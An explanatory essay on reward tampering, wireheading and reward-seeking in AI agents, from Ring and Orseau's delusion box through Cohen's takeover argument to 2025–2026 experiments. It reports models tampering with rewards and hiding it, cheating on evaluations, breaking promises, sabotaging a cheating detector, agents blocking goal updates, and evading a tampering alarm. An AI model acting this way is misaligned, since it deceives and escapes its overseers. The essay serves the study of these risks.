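Ring and Orseau asked what ideal agents would do if they could rewrite their own observations in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They based the agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the best expected result. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a small program *d* to a device called the delusion box. The world produces an observation *o*ᵉ, the box runs *d* on it, and the agent receives *d*(*o*ᵉ). At first, *d* leaves the observation unchanged.

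The four agents they considered differ only in what they value and how far ahead they look.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high number in the reward part of its observation | Sets the number to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved, the sooner the better | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
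| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Mostly leaves the box alone |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let *p* be the probability that it does, and *r̄* the reward the agent expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth more than *p*. Leaving it alone is worth less than *pr̄* + (1 − *p*), even if a world without a box would give perfect reward. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

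$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an expected reward of 0.5, that means a probability of two thirds. The goal-seeking agent may need a far lower probability, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If honest work would take ten steps and the box could display success in three, the agent switches to the box by the time *p* passes 2⁻⁷ (less than 1 per cent).

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because it can't learn anything from observations it has written itself. Once it knows that it has a box, the program's output can't rule out any more environments, but observations of the world behind the box still might. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes this kind of agent as exploring its world without needing a teacher, and Ring and Orseau suggest that it may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But it resists the box only because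 the box can't fake what it seeks. Few people need a machine whose only aim is to find things out, and someone who wants a clean office still has to find an agent that values clean offices.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agents' code, which makes them mortal. The reinforcement-learning agent can already give itself perfect reward, so its only remaining risk is losing the code that operates the box. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is exactly that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can also still observe the world accurately, since it only has to overwrite the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to overwrite everything they see, so they might first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. Most of this is informal argument rather than proof, as Ring and Orseau acknowledge.

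### Judging the outcome instead of the score

In the usual theory, an agent sits outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to Alexei, who plays a video game with a controller and a screen and never has to think about himself. The paper's other character, Emmy, is part of the world she is trying to improve and is made of the same stuff. For an agent like Emmy, the machinery that computes its reward is another object it can act on.

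The proposed remedy changes what the agent calculates when it compares plans. An ordinary reward-maximiser predicts the score it will receive. The alternative is an agent that predicts the outcome and scores that prediction itself, using the goal it has now:

$$\text{score-predicting: } \mathbb{E}[\text{reward received}\mid a]\qquad\text{outcome-scoring: } \mathbb{E}[U(\text{outcome})\mid a]$$

Suppose a cleaning robot could rewire its scorer to output a score of one million while the office stays filthy. The score-predicting robot rewires the scorer because it predicts a score of one million. The outcome-scoring robot also knows that the scorer would output one million, but it uses *U* to evaluate the predicted state of the office, and *U* assigns a low value to a filthy office. Demski has made the same structural point about wireheading.

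There are several versions of the remedy. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed that an agent should have utility functions over its whole history of actions and observations, and should learn which one is right. If *h* is a possible history, the agent values an action *a* at

$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here *P(U | h)* is the probability, given that history, that *U* is the correct utility function. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used only its observations, so it could not penalise faked ones. Dewey's histories also include the agent's actions, so a utility function can give a low value to a history in which the agent programmed a delusion box and then received favourable observations.

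The formula has a weak point in *P(U | h)*. If the agent can choose what evidence it gets about its goal, it may be able to steer this probability towards a goal that is easy to achieve. An agent that doesn't know whether its designers want rocks or diamonds might persuade someone to say "rocks", because rocks are more common. To prevent this, the designers would need a rule for *P(U | h)* that doesn't count evidence the agent has manufactured.

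Bill Hibbard's 2012 version defines utility over the agent's model of the world. The model would include the delusion box and whatever is happening behind it, so the agent could ignore the box and pursue what is behind it. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard calls this the natural way to avoid wireheading. It requires an accurate model, but he points out that an agent with an inaccurate one has simpler problems. For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair.

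That is a fair reply for ordinary mistakes about the world, which people can often discover. An agent would find it harder to discover a mistake about which part of its model the goal refers to, because it would judge its results by the same mistaken goal.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study a third version called current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. They credit Dewey and others with earlier discussions of the idea. Let *S*<sub>k</sub> be the state of the world at a future step *k*, and Θ<sub>k</sub> the settings of the reward program at that step. An ordinary agent planning at time *t* maximises the first of these sums, and a current-RF agent maximises the second:

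$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k R(S_k;\Theta_k)\right]\qquad\qquad\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k R(S_k;\Theta_t)\right]$$

The current-RF agent differs from the ordinary agent only in applying today's reward settings to every future state. Everitt and colleagues use a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. In their illustration, the grid has one diamond and three rocks, so the best score without tampering is 1. Suppose the agent could reverse the sign on rocks. The ordinary agent would do so and push everything into the goal area, for a score of 4. The current-RF agent can foresee the same 4, but it values that state at 1 − 3 = −2, so it doesn't change the reward program.

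### Tampering with the rule and tampering with its inputs

The grid example assumes that the reward function receives the true positions of the rocks and diamonds. If it receives a camera image instead, the agent can hang a picture of a diamond-filled goal area in front of the camera. The current reward function would give that image a high score, so a current-RF agent has as much reason to hang the picture as an ordinary agent does.

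Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of tampering. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, the program's output, or the feedback that trains it. They mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, which a capable agent might use to set its own score. A hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer could write itself an update that always gives the maximum reward. In reward-function-input tampering, the agent leaves the program alone and corrupts its information about the world, as it does with a delusion box.

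Tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs need different remedies. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, say that current-RF optimisation avoids tampering with the reward function. To avoid tampering with the inputs as well, an agent needs something like Hibbard's utility over a modelled world. The longer paper argues that combining design principles for the two problems can remove the agent's incentive for either kind of tampering.

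Everitt and colleagues base that conclusion on causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it can affect. Tampering can only be a means to reward if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through the tampering, to the reward the agent is maximising. If the agent judges every future by its present reward function, later changes to that function can affect the reward it is maximising only through its own later actions. Everitt and colleagues note that a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't show that one exists, because an arrow only means that one thing *may* affect another. A designer who leaves out a real arrow could also conclude that an agent is safe when it isn't.

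Most of the cases they discuss are hypothetical, since agents at the time mostly could not tamper seriously. They mention a suggestion that social media algorithms influence users' moods to produce more "likes". They would count this as tampering by existing systems if it is true and the algorithms are meant to show people useful things.

Michael Cohen (2022) argues in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that this work partly addresses the wrong problem. He calls reward-function tampering a "phantom" problem for an agent that plans with a model of the world. If designers give the agent a known reward function, it has no need to model that function as an object it could alter. He takes input tampering seriously, but says the proposed solution requires an environment the agent already knows, so designers would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand,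 which they don't know how to do.

In effect, Cohen accepts that scoring outcomes with a fixed, known function stops an agent from rewriting that function, but he denies that designers of a general-purpose agent could supply a function that refers to the right things in the world. If they can't, the agent has to learn its goal, and the obvious evidence is the reward it has received so far.

### A robot that learns its goal from a display

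Suppose an office robot learns its goal from rewards that appear on a display. When it cleans, it does 6 units of good and the display shows 6. The robot can also tamper with the display, which does no good but makes the display show 10.

| | Good achieved | Number displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest cleaning | 6 | 6 |
| Tampering | 0 | 10 |

Nobody has told the robot whether its goal concerns the office or the display. Let *c* be its credence, or degree of belief, that the display is what counts. Then

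$$\text{value of tampering}=10c+0(1-c)=10c,\qquad \text{value of cleaning}=6c+6(1-c)=6$$

so the robot tampers when *c* is above 0.6.

It might seem that a long record of honest work would bring *c* down. But on every honest day the two hypotheses predict the same number, and by Bayes's rule

$$\frac{c_{\text{new}}}{1-c_{\text{new}}}=\frac{c}{1-c}\times\frac{P(\text{record}\mid\text{display counts})}{P(\text{record}\mid\text{office counts})}=\frac{c}{1-c}\times 1$$

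A robot that starts with a credence of 0.3 still has a credence of 0.3 after a thousand days of cleaning. It keeps cleaning only because its designers happened to start it below 0.6. A robot that started at 0.7 would also have cleaned for a thousand days if its owners had kept the display out of reach, but it would tamper with the display on the first day they left it unguarded.

This robot already has the structure that the remedy calls for. It predicts outcomes and scores them with its current estimate of its goal, rather than predicting what score a future version of itself will be given. It may still tamper, because a number on a display is also part of the world, and the robot can't rule out that its goal concerns that number.

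Whether the robot tampers also depends on the largest reward it could fake. It would tamper at any credence above 0.06 if the display could show up to 100, but only above about 0.92 if the display stopped at 6.5. Capping the reward just above the most that honest work can earn would therefore help, though the designers would need to know roughly how much that is.

### Testing the two readings

The robot could also find out by experiment. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a 2022 paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would run such an experiment and then take control of its reward. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for general readers in The Decoder.

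In one thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is whatever number the camera sees. The agent's past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera sees. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. It then remembers receiving the reward written on the paper, so it discards the idea that reward follows the box. From then on it tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

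The robot with the display shows why such a test can be attractive even to an agent that thinks the display probably isn't what counts. Suppose it has *N* days left, can undo the tampering, and will learn the answer for certain from one day's test. If the display counts, it earns 10 on every day. If the office counts, it loses one day's cleaning and then works honestly. Testing is better than cleaning every day when

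$$10cN+6(1-c)(N-1)>6N,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad c>\frac{3}{2N+3}$$

With one day left, the threshold is 0.6, as before. With ten days it is 0.13, and with a thousand it is about 0.0015. A patient agent will therefore test a hypothesis that it considers very unlikely, because the loss from one bad day is small compared with the possible gain from a thousand better ones. If it couldn't undo the tampering, the threshold would stay at 0.6 however many days it had.

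What the test can show depends on what the robot is uncertain about. If it wants to know what determines the reward it *receives*, tampering will produce a 10 and refute the hypothesis about the office, because the reward arrives through the display. But if it wants to know what its designers *meant* the reward to measure, both hypotheses predict a 10 on a display that the robot has altered itself. The robot then learns nothing from the test and is in the same position as Alice with her two buttons and green light. It would need other evidence, perhaps an explanation from the designers.

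The argument applies most directly to the first kind of agent, which plans to maximise the reward it will receive. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne extend it to agents that infer their goal from people's choices. That evidence also reaches the agent through physical sensors, so the agent could hypothesise that its goal concerns the sensor readings themselves.

Cohen and Hutter expect that the agent would never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever. It could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering people, so it would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent had a similar reason to protect its own code once its delusion box gave it perfect reward.

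### The assumptions and the replies to them

The argument rests on six assumptions, each of which Cohen defends in his essay. The first four imply that the agent will take control of its reward, and the catastrophe follows only if the last two also hold.

1. *A sufficiently advanced agent can form hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person can.* Cohen's example is an AI treating a depressed patient, which would have to think of possible causes as well as a therapist does. Critics reply that an agent may earn reward without trying to explain or maximise it, as a chess program could simply by trying to win. Cohen answers that this won't work in unfamiliar settings. An agent that gets fifty tries at each of a series of new video games has to work out what produces reward and then go after it. That seems right for the games. It doesn't settle whether the agent would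 want reward elsewhere, which depends on what its training produces.

2. *An agent planning under uncertainty will probably understand the costs and benefits of learning, and act rationally on them.* Some designs avoid this assumption. One is a pessimistic agent, which Cohen has constructed in theory, and another is a quantiliser, which picks at random from the better actions that a person might plausibly take, instead of looking for the best action of all. Developers already do something similar when they keep a trained language model close to one that imitates human text. Cohen expects this to become much less useful once agents are generally better than people.

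3. *The agent won't have a strong initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical signal.* Cohen concedes that some agents will. If an agent has only ever seen chessboards, "the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is far simpler than a theory about the Earth, a computer and a memory cell. But he thinks economically useful agents will mostly have to model the real world, which removes most of that advantage.

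4. *The agent can test the two hypotheses cheaply.* A short-sighted agent avoids this assumption, because a test uses up more of the future it cares about. So does an agent that knows it will never see its reward again, since no test could then tell it anything. Cohen thinks the second agent would pursue a weighted average of the two goals. With the magic box, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, and also try to make the world good. The office robot would do the same if it could tamper after it had finished cleaning. Doing both is worth 10*c* + 6(1 − *c*), or 6 + 4*c*, which is more than cleaning alone for any *c* above zero.

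5. *If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with enough actions available.* Cohen's own counter-example is an AI sealed in a room with its human operator. Any threat to the seal ends the episode, so the agent couldn't earn reward in that episode by influencing the outside world. He expects few developers to put up with the inconvenience unless the law requires it.

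6. *A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.* Someone might reply that nobody will ever build an agent able to outcompete humanity. Cohen answers that his argument is only about agents that advanced, and he makes no claim about one that is merely as clever as Einstein.

Cohen also estimates how often the assumptions will fail. He is deliberately optimistic and gives the highest chances he is prepared to defend. He gives a 25 per cent chance that at least 35 per cent of the extremely advanced agents that incautious developers run will violate the third assumption, and a 10 per cent chance that every one of those agents will violate at least one assumption. These are personal judgements with no data behind them. He thinks the argument is weakest at the second, third and fourth assumptions, which he expects more agents to violate than the others.

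Those three are also easier to influence than the rest. Designers can shorten an agent's horizon, keep it close to human behaviour, or stop showing it rewards after training. All of these have drawbacks, since long-term planning and continual learning are, in Cohen's view, among the things developers will most want.

### Corrupted rewards and richer feedback

Everitt and four co-authors treated false rewards more generally in 2017. In their model, each state has a true reward, but the agent sees only an observed reward, which may be corrupt. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The agent knows that corruption is possible but doesn't know which states are corrupt.

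Without some limit on how the reward signal can be corrupted, no learning method can guarantee good results. For every world in which a state is truly good, there is a mirror-image world in which it is truly bad and the sensor shows the same number, so an agent that does well in one must do badly in the other. Even the best agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

Letting the agent learn about a state's reward from other states can help. In ordinary RL, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so if that state is corrupt, the agent's only report of its reward is too. With what Everitt and his co-authors call decoupled feedback, the agent may learn the shower's reward while standing in the hall. If at most *q* states are corrupt, and more than 2*q* states give reports about the shower, most of those reports must be correct. With one corrupt state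 and three reports, two will give the shower's reward as 0, and the agent can disregard the corrupt report of 10.

They also found that some randomness can help when such feedback isn't available. Suppose 100 states have observed rewards of at least 6, and the only corrupt one has an observed reward of 10 but a true reward of 0. An agent that maximises observed reward always goes to the corrupt state and gets nothing. An agent that picks among the 100 at random gets a true reward of at least 5.94 on average. Quantilisers use the same idea, and they also give up some of the benefit of finding the best state.

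Decoupled feedback depends on the limit *q*. That limit is reasonable for a faulty sensor, because the robot's preferences don't affect how many places the sensor is faulty in. It is less reasonable for an agent that can choose how much to corrupt. If the robot can tamper with two of the three reports, the majority will be wrong.

Cohen doubts that richer feedback would solve the problem for advanced agents. Suppose people tell the agent how good the world would be after sequences of actions and observations, including ones it has never tried. One of those sequences might secretly launch other programs that seize power while the agent's observations stay normal. The people rating it would see nothing wrong and rate it highly. In Cohen's view, the agent would then learn what looks good to them, as happens with RLHF in Lang and colleagues' model.

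Everitt and his co-authors disagree with Cohen less than it seems. They show that an agent can find the truth if enough of the reports are sound, while Cohen describes a case in which all the reports share a blind spot. So the number of reports matters less than whether a single mistake or act of tampering could affect most of them.

Designers could also watch for tampering. Cohen suggests never giving a reward above 0.9 and checking whether the agent's model predicts a reward of 1. If it does, the agent presumably expects to take control of the reward signal, and the designers can shut it down. But if they train the agent to avoid setting off this alarm, it can plan to give itself slightly less than 1.

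### Badly specified goals about the world

An agent that has no interest in its reward signal can still have a bad goal. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, repeat an example from Yudkowsky in which one happy experience is replayed everywhere until the heat death of the universe. The happiness is real, but most people find the result repulsive because it leaves out variety and growth. Similarly, a cleaning robot that wanted as little mess in the office as possible might lock the staff out. It would be right about the state of the office and would have no reason to cover or tamper with its sensors.

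The remedy for wireheading can also make such a mistake harder to correct. Everitt and Hutter distinguish agents that consider that their policy may change from agents that plan as if it never will. Suppose the designers notice that the robot is locking the staff out, and prepare an update that makes it value a working office instead. An agent of the first kind can foresee that the update would lead it to let the staff back in. That would create more mess, which its current goal is to avoid, so it has a reason to block the update. An agent of the second kind has no such reason because it doesn't take the update into account, though it would keep locking the staff out until somebody installed the update. It also has no reason to protect its goal from accidental damage or from an intruder.

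## Do trained AI systems act on beliefs about their own reward?

In a thought experiment, the author decides whether the robot's goal is a clean office or a high score. Developers who train a language model choose the rewards but not the resulting goal, so they have to find out what goal, if any, the trained model has.

### Reward as a chisel

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argued that training an agent with reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. Many people who worked on AI safety had assumed that a capable agent trained with RL would want it. Turner also argued that a reward function is not a utility function, because it is used to change the agent, not to rank outcomes for it.

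Both claims come from looking at what common training methods do with the number. In the simplest policy-gradient method, when an agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and the evaluator gives it a reward *R*, the algorithm changes the agent's weights θ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here α is a small constant, and the gradient is the direction that makes the same action more likely. The reward sets the size of the change, but the policy π doesn't need to receive or represent it. Turner compares reward to a chisel that carves patterns of thought into the network.

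Suppose a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin. On Turner's account, each reward strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising a wrapper and moving towards it. If the robot later discovers a button that sets its reward to the maximum, those computations give it no reason to press the button. A clever robot might even avoid the button, because it could foresee that pressing it would train it to want to press the button, and that it would then put less rubbish in the bin.

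Two reward functions illustrate the second claim. Both give the same rewards for rubbish, but one gives 10 for pressing the button and the other gives −10. As utility functions, they imply opposite choices about the button. But if the robot never presses it during training, both produce the same updates and therefore the same robot.

### Planners, buttons and what comes before reward

Turner's mechanism depends on the training method. MuZero learns a model that predicts rewards and uses it to search for moves with a high predicted total reward. Predicted reward is part of every decision such a program makes, so it could press a button it had never tried. Turner later added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't include this kind of search.

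AI companies use policy-gradient methods on language models, but these models may still act on beliefs about their reward. A language model has read about reinforcement learning during pretraining, and it can plan in its chain of thought. If thinking about what the evaluator will accept helps it score well, training will strengthen that way of thinking through the mechanism Turner describes.

Another reply is that the agent may press the button before it has settled habits. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of pressing the button in each episode, it has about a 10 per cent chance of pressing it at least once in a thousand episodes, and over a 99.99 per cent chance in a hundred thousand. Each press then makes the next one more likely.

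A 2024 experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how rarely a model might tamper with its reward before training has reinforced tampering. Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. According to *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), the model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and tried to hide this in seven of them. At that rate, a training run with a thousand such episodes would have about a 75 per cent chance of containing at least one case for the algorithm to reinforce. The experiment shows that language models can generalise from flattery to tampering, but it is weak evidence of how often current models do, because the researchers built the tasks to encourage this behaviour and the models of that period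 are long out of date.

Byrnes takes a position between Turner's and the older assumption. He thinks an agent comes to want whatever reliably precedes reward. For the robot, that could be rubbish going into the bin, but his case against behaviourist rewards implies that a floor that looks clean to the evaluator predicts reward better. So Byrnes can agree with Turner that an agent doesn't automatically want reward, and still expect it to end up wanting something very close to reward.

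### Telling a reward-seeker from an agent with good habits

An agent that scores well might be pursuing reward, pursuing what its user wants, or following habits that happen to work. In one well-known experiment, an agent in a video game earned reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, but no one could tell this from its scores while the coin stayed there.

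The remedy is to change one thing at a time and tell the agent about it.

| What changes | Agent with a fixed habit | Agent that wants what the user wants | Reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator rewards | Carries on as before | Carries on as before | Follows the evaluator |
| What the user wants | Carries on as before | Follows the user | Carries on as before |

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use this idea to define and measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the evaluator rewards. They call the evaluator a grader, a term that includes monitors that watch a model after training. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

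A simple version of the test puts the evaluator's preference in the prompt. In one case, a user asked an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata indicated that an evaluator would reward even numbers. The model reasoned about the conflict and answered 4.

This method can easily mislead, even though that result looks conclusive. GPT-5.5 treated a similar conflict as a test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. Another model said that it should side with the users *because that is what graders will reward*. That model's behaviour would put it in the middle column of the table, but its reasoning would put it in the last.

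### Changing what a model believes

To avoid this problem, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through further training. They had a language model write thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, describing a world where the evaluator rewarded one style of code and somebody else preferred the opposite. They then trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. None of the documents described how AI systems behave, so the models had no examples of AI behavior to imitate.

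They had to include the second party because a model might reasonably think that users want whatever the evaluator rewards. If *f* is a style of code, such as single quotation marks, the measure is

$$\text{gap}=P(f\mid\text{evaluator wants }f\text{, user wants the opposite})-P(f\mid\text{evaluator wants the opposite, user wants }f)$$

The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the evaluator, −1 for one that always follows the user, and 0 for one that ignores both. The researchers also used OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law in place of the user.

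Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, one trained to please the evaluator, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the evaluator. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, which had to overcome an existing preference for the evaluator. But documents that somehow made the evaluator more persuasive would have had the same effect, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out such influences.

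But a constant bias of that kind would not explain their main result. They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run that aimed to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the evaluator as training went on. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the European law, the gap changed comparatively little, so the increase wasn't just a result of later models absorbing the documents' content better. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

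The same method can test whether a model's honesty depends on what it thinks is rewarded. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then couldn't finish its work without it. The documents said either that the evaluator rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the evaluator rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the evaluator rewarded honesty |
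|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the evaluator roughly doubled the early model's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late model's odds by about 68. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

The late model was already breaking its promise at nearly the 87 per cent rate before it read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. The belief that honesty would be rewarded changed its behaviour. That is good news if the evaluator does reward honesty, but it also means that the model kept its word for a reason that could disappear.

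All of these o3 checkpoints lacked the safety training that developers normally add before releasing a model. But gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI has released, favoured the evaluator by an average of 33 percentage points when choosing between two ways of building a list in Python.

### What does a model learn from cheating?

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, which had picked up cheating less strongly. The fake documents were about coding style and never mentioned the cheats, so these models seem to have learned something broader than a set of cheats.

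A model can cheat without thinking about reward. For example, it might have learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" without knowing why this works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same researchers, points out that a model that does think about reward may also have no need to cheat.

How far cheating spreads seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After training on some of these, models in the GPT-OSS family cheated significantly more with exploits they had not seen. Models in the Qwen family did so only when the researchers explicitly asked them to hack. This puts the Qwen models closer to Turner's picture of narrow habits than the GPT-OSS models, whose behavior is closer to a general interest in passing the tests.

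A model that learns to cheat for reward can also start to misbehave in ways that earn no reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in real Anthropic coding environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One of the cheats made the program exit with a success code before any test could fail. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector of cheating, it sabotaged the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

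The same study found that the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent when the training prompts told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, and the rewards were the same with and without the new prompts. This supports Turner's first claim, since what the model became depended on how it understood the rewarded behaviour, as well as on the reward. The wider misbehaviour is also hard to explain as a desire for reward, because most of it earned none. Sabotaging the detector is perhaps an exception, because a working detector would make future cheating harder.

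*Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) comes closest to testing what models do when researchers move the score. Che and Wu trained models in MoneyWorld, an artificial environment that displays a payoff to the agent, such as a balance or a dashboard. The models learned to put the displayed payoff ahead of their real task, even in kinds of task they had not trained on, and followed the payoff wherever the researchers moved it. Models that trained without seeing a payoff stayed honest. The training contained nothing about safety, yet when a dashboard showed a payoff for unsafe actions, the models gave up safe actions they otherwise always took. They returned to the safe actions once the researchers hid the display.

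A fixed habit like running to the right can't explain this, because the models tracked the payoff as it moved. But their return to safe behaviour when the dashboard was hidden suggests that they had learned to respond to a visible number, rather than to want reward whether or not they could see it. An agent that wanted reward in that way might have tried to work out what the hidden dashboard would have paid. Byrnes's account fits the result well, since the displayed payoff is the kind of thing that reliably precedes reward. Che and Wu call the behaviour an addiction and report that it appears in models of different sizes and families, though all the evidence comes from an artificial environment built around a visible payoff.

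### Cheating during evaluations

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on the tests used to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer, or used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

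When METR counted the attempts that involved cheating as failures, as it usually does, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. The estimate was 71 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. In RL training, cheating is also counted as success whenever the evaluator misses it.

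METR also thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The wording could change the model's beliefs about what the scorer will accept, or the model could be reacting to certain phrases, so we can't determine the motive from the cheating rate alone.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason the agents gave in their chains of thought for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

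Such reasoning is now well documented, though it doesn't always appear in what the model writes. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints in the promise experiment mentioned the evaluator in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but aimed their final action at it in 39 to 42 per cent. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs that the model was aware of an evaluator in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the evaluator in Claude Fable 5, the model's training reward fell, so the representation was affecting its behaviour. Most of the effect was on style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no large change in the model's worse tendencies.

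METR found the open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less of this behaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Reward as an end or as a means

A model that reliably follows its beliefs about the evaluator may want reward for its own sake, or only as a way to avoid retraining or gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both motives, because they lead to the same behaviour while an evaluator is watching. The 87 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that the late checkpoint acted on beliefs about its reward in that task, but not that it had a stable desire for reward across situations. The researchers treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. They suggest that a model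 might rely on simple habits in ordinary conversation and think about evaluators only when a task resembles its training.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other possible goals. An AI might want each of its actions to be reinforced, or it might want companies to deploy it, whatever its reward. These goals are about as simple as wanting reward, and an AI with either of them would do about as well in training. Redwood Research thinks experiments would probably expose an idealised reward-seeker at first, but that some AIs with related goals pose different risks. For example, an AI that wanted deployment would have a reason to refuse an offer of reward for bad behaviour if it thought accepting would count against its release.

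Safety training makes the motive harder to identify. In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a reader noticed that the released o3 scored lower than the checkpoints without safety training. The reader suggested that capability training creates a drive towards reward or towards looking good, and that safety training then removes or at least masks it. The reader added that further RL would probably bring the drive back. The person who replied agreed, but only as a qualitative impression. Researchers could test whether the drive is removed or masked by repeating the promise experiment on the released model. If the model's honesty no longer changed with its beliefs about the evaluator, that would favour removal.

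## When a reward estimates an unseen payoff, whose decision theory does the agent follow?

Suppose an agent wants only the highest score, and an evaluator must estimate what the agent achieved because it can't see the result. In a Newcomb-like problem, that estimate depends on the evaluator's decision theory. The agent also needs a decision theory to judge which act will score best. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, works out which of the two theories describes what the agent does.

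### Approval-directed agents

An approval-directed agent chooses its actions to maximise the score an evaluator gives them, instead of trying to bring about particular states of the world. Paul Christiano, who came up with the idea, describes in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* an agent that picks the action its human operator would rate highest after thinking it over.

Christiano argues that the designers of an agent guided by its operator's approval don't have to commit to a decision theory. If their best current theory recommended something plainly repugnant, the operator would disapprove, and the agent wouldn't do it. Designers who build a theory into an agent with its own goals don't have this safeguard.

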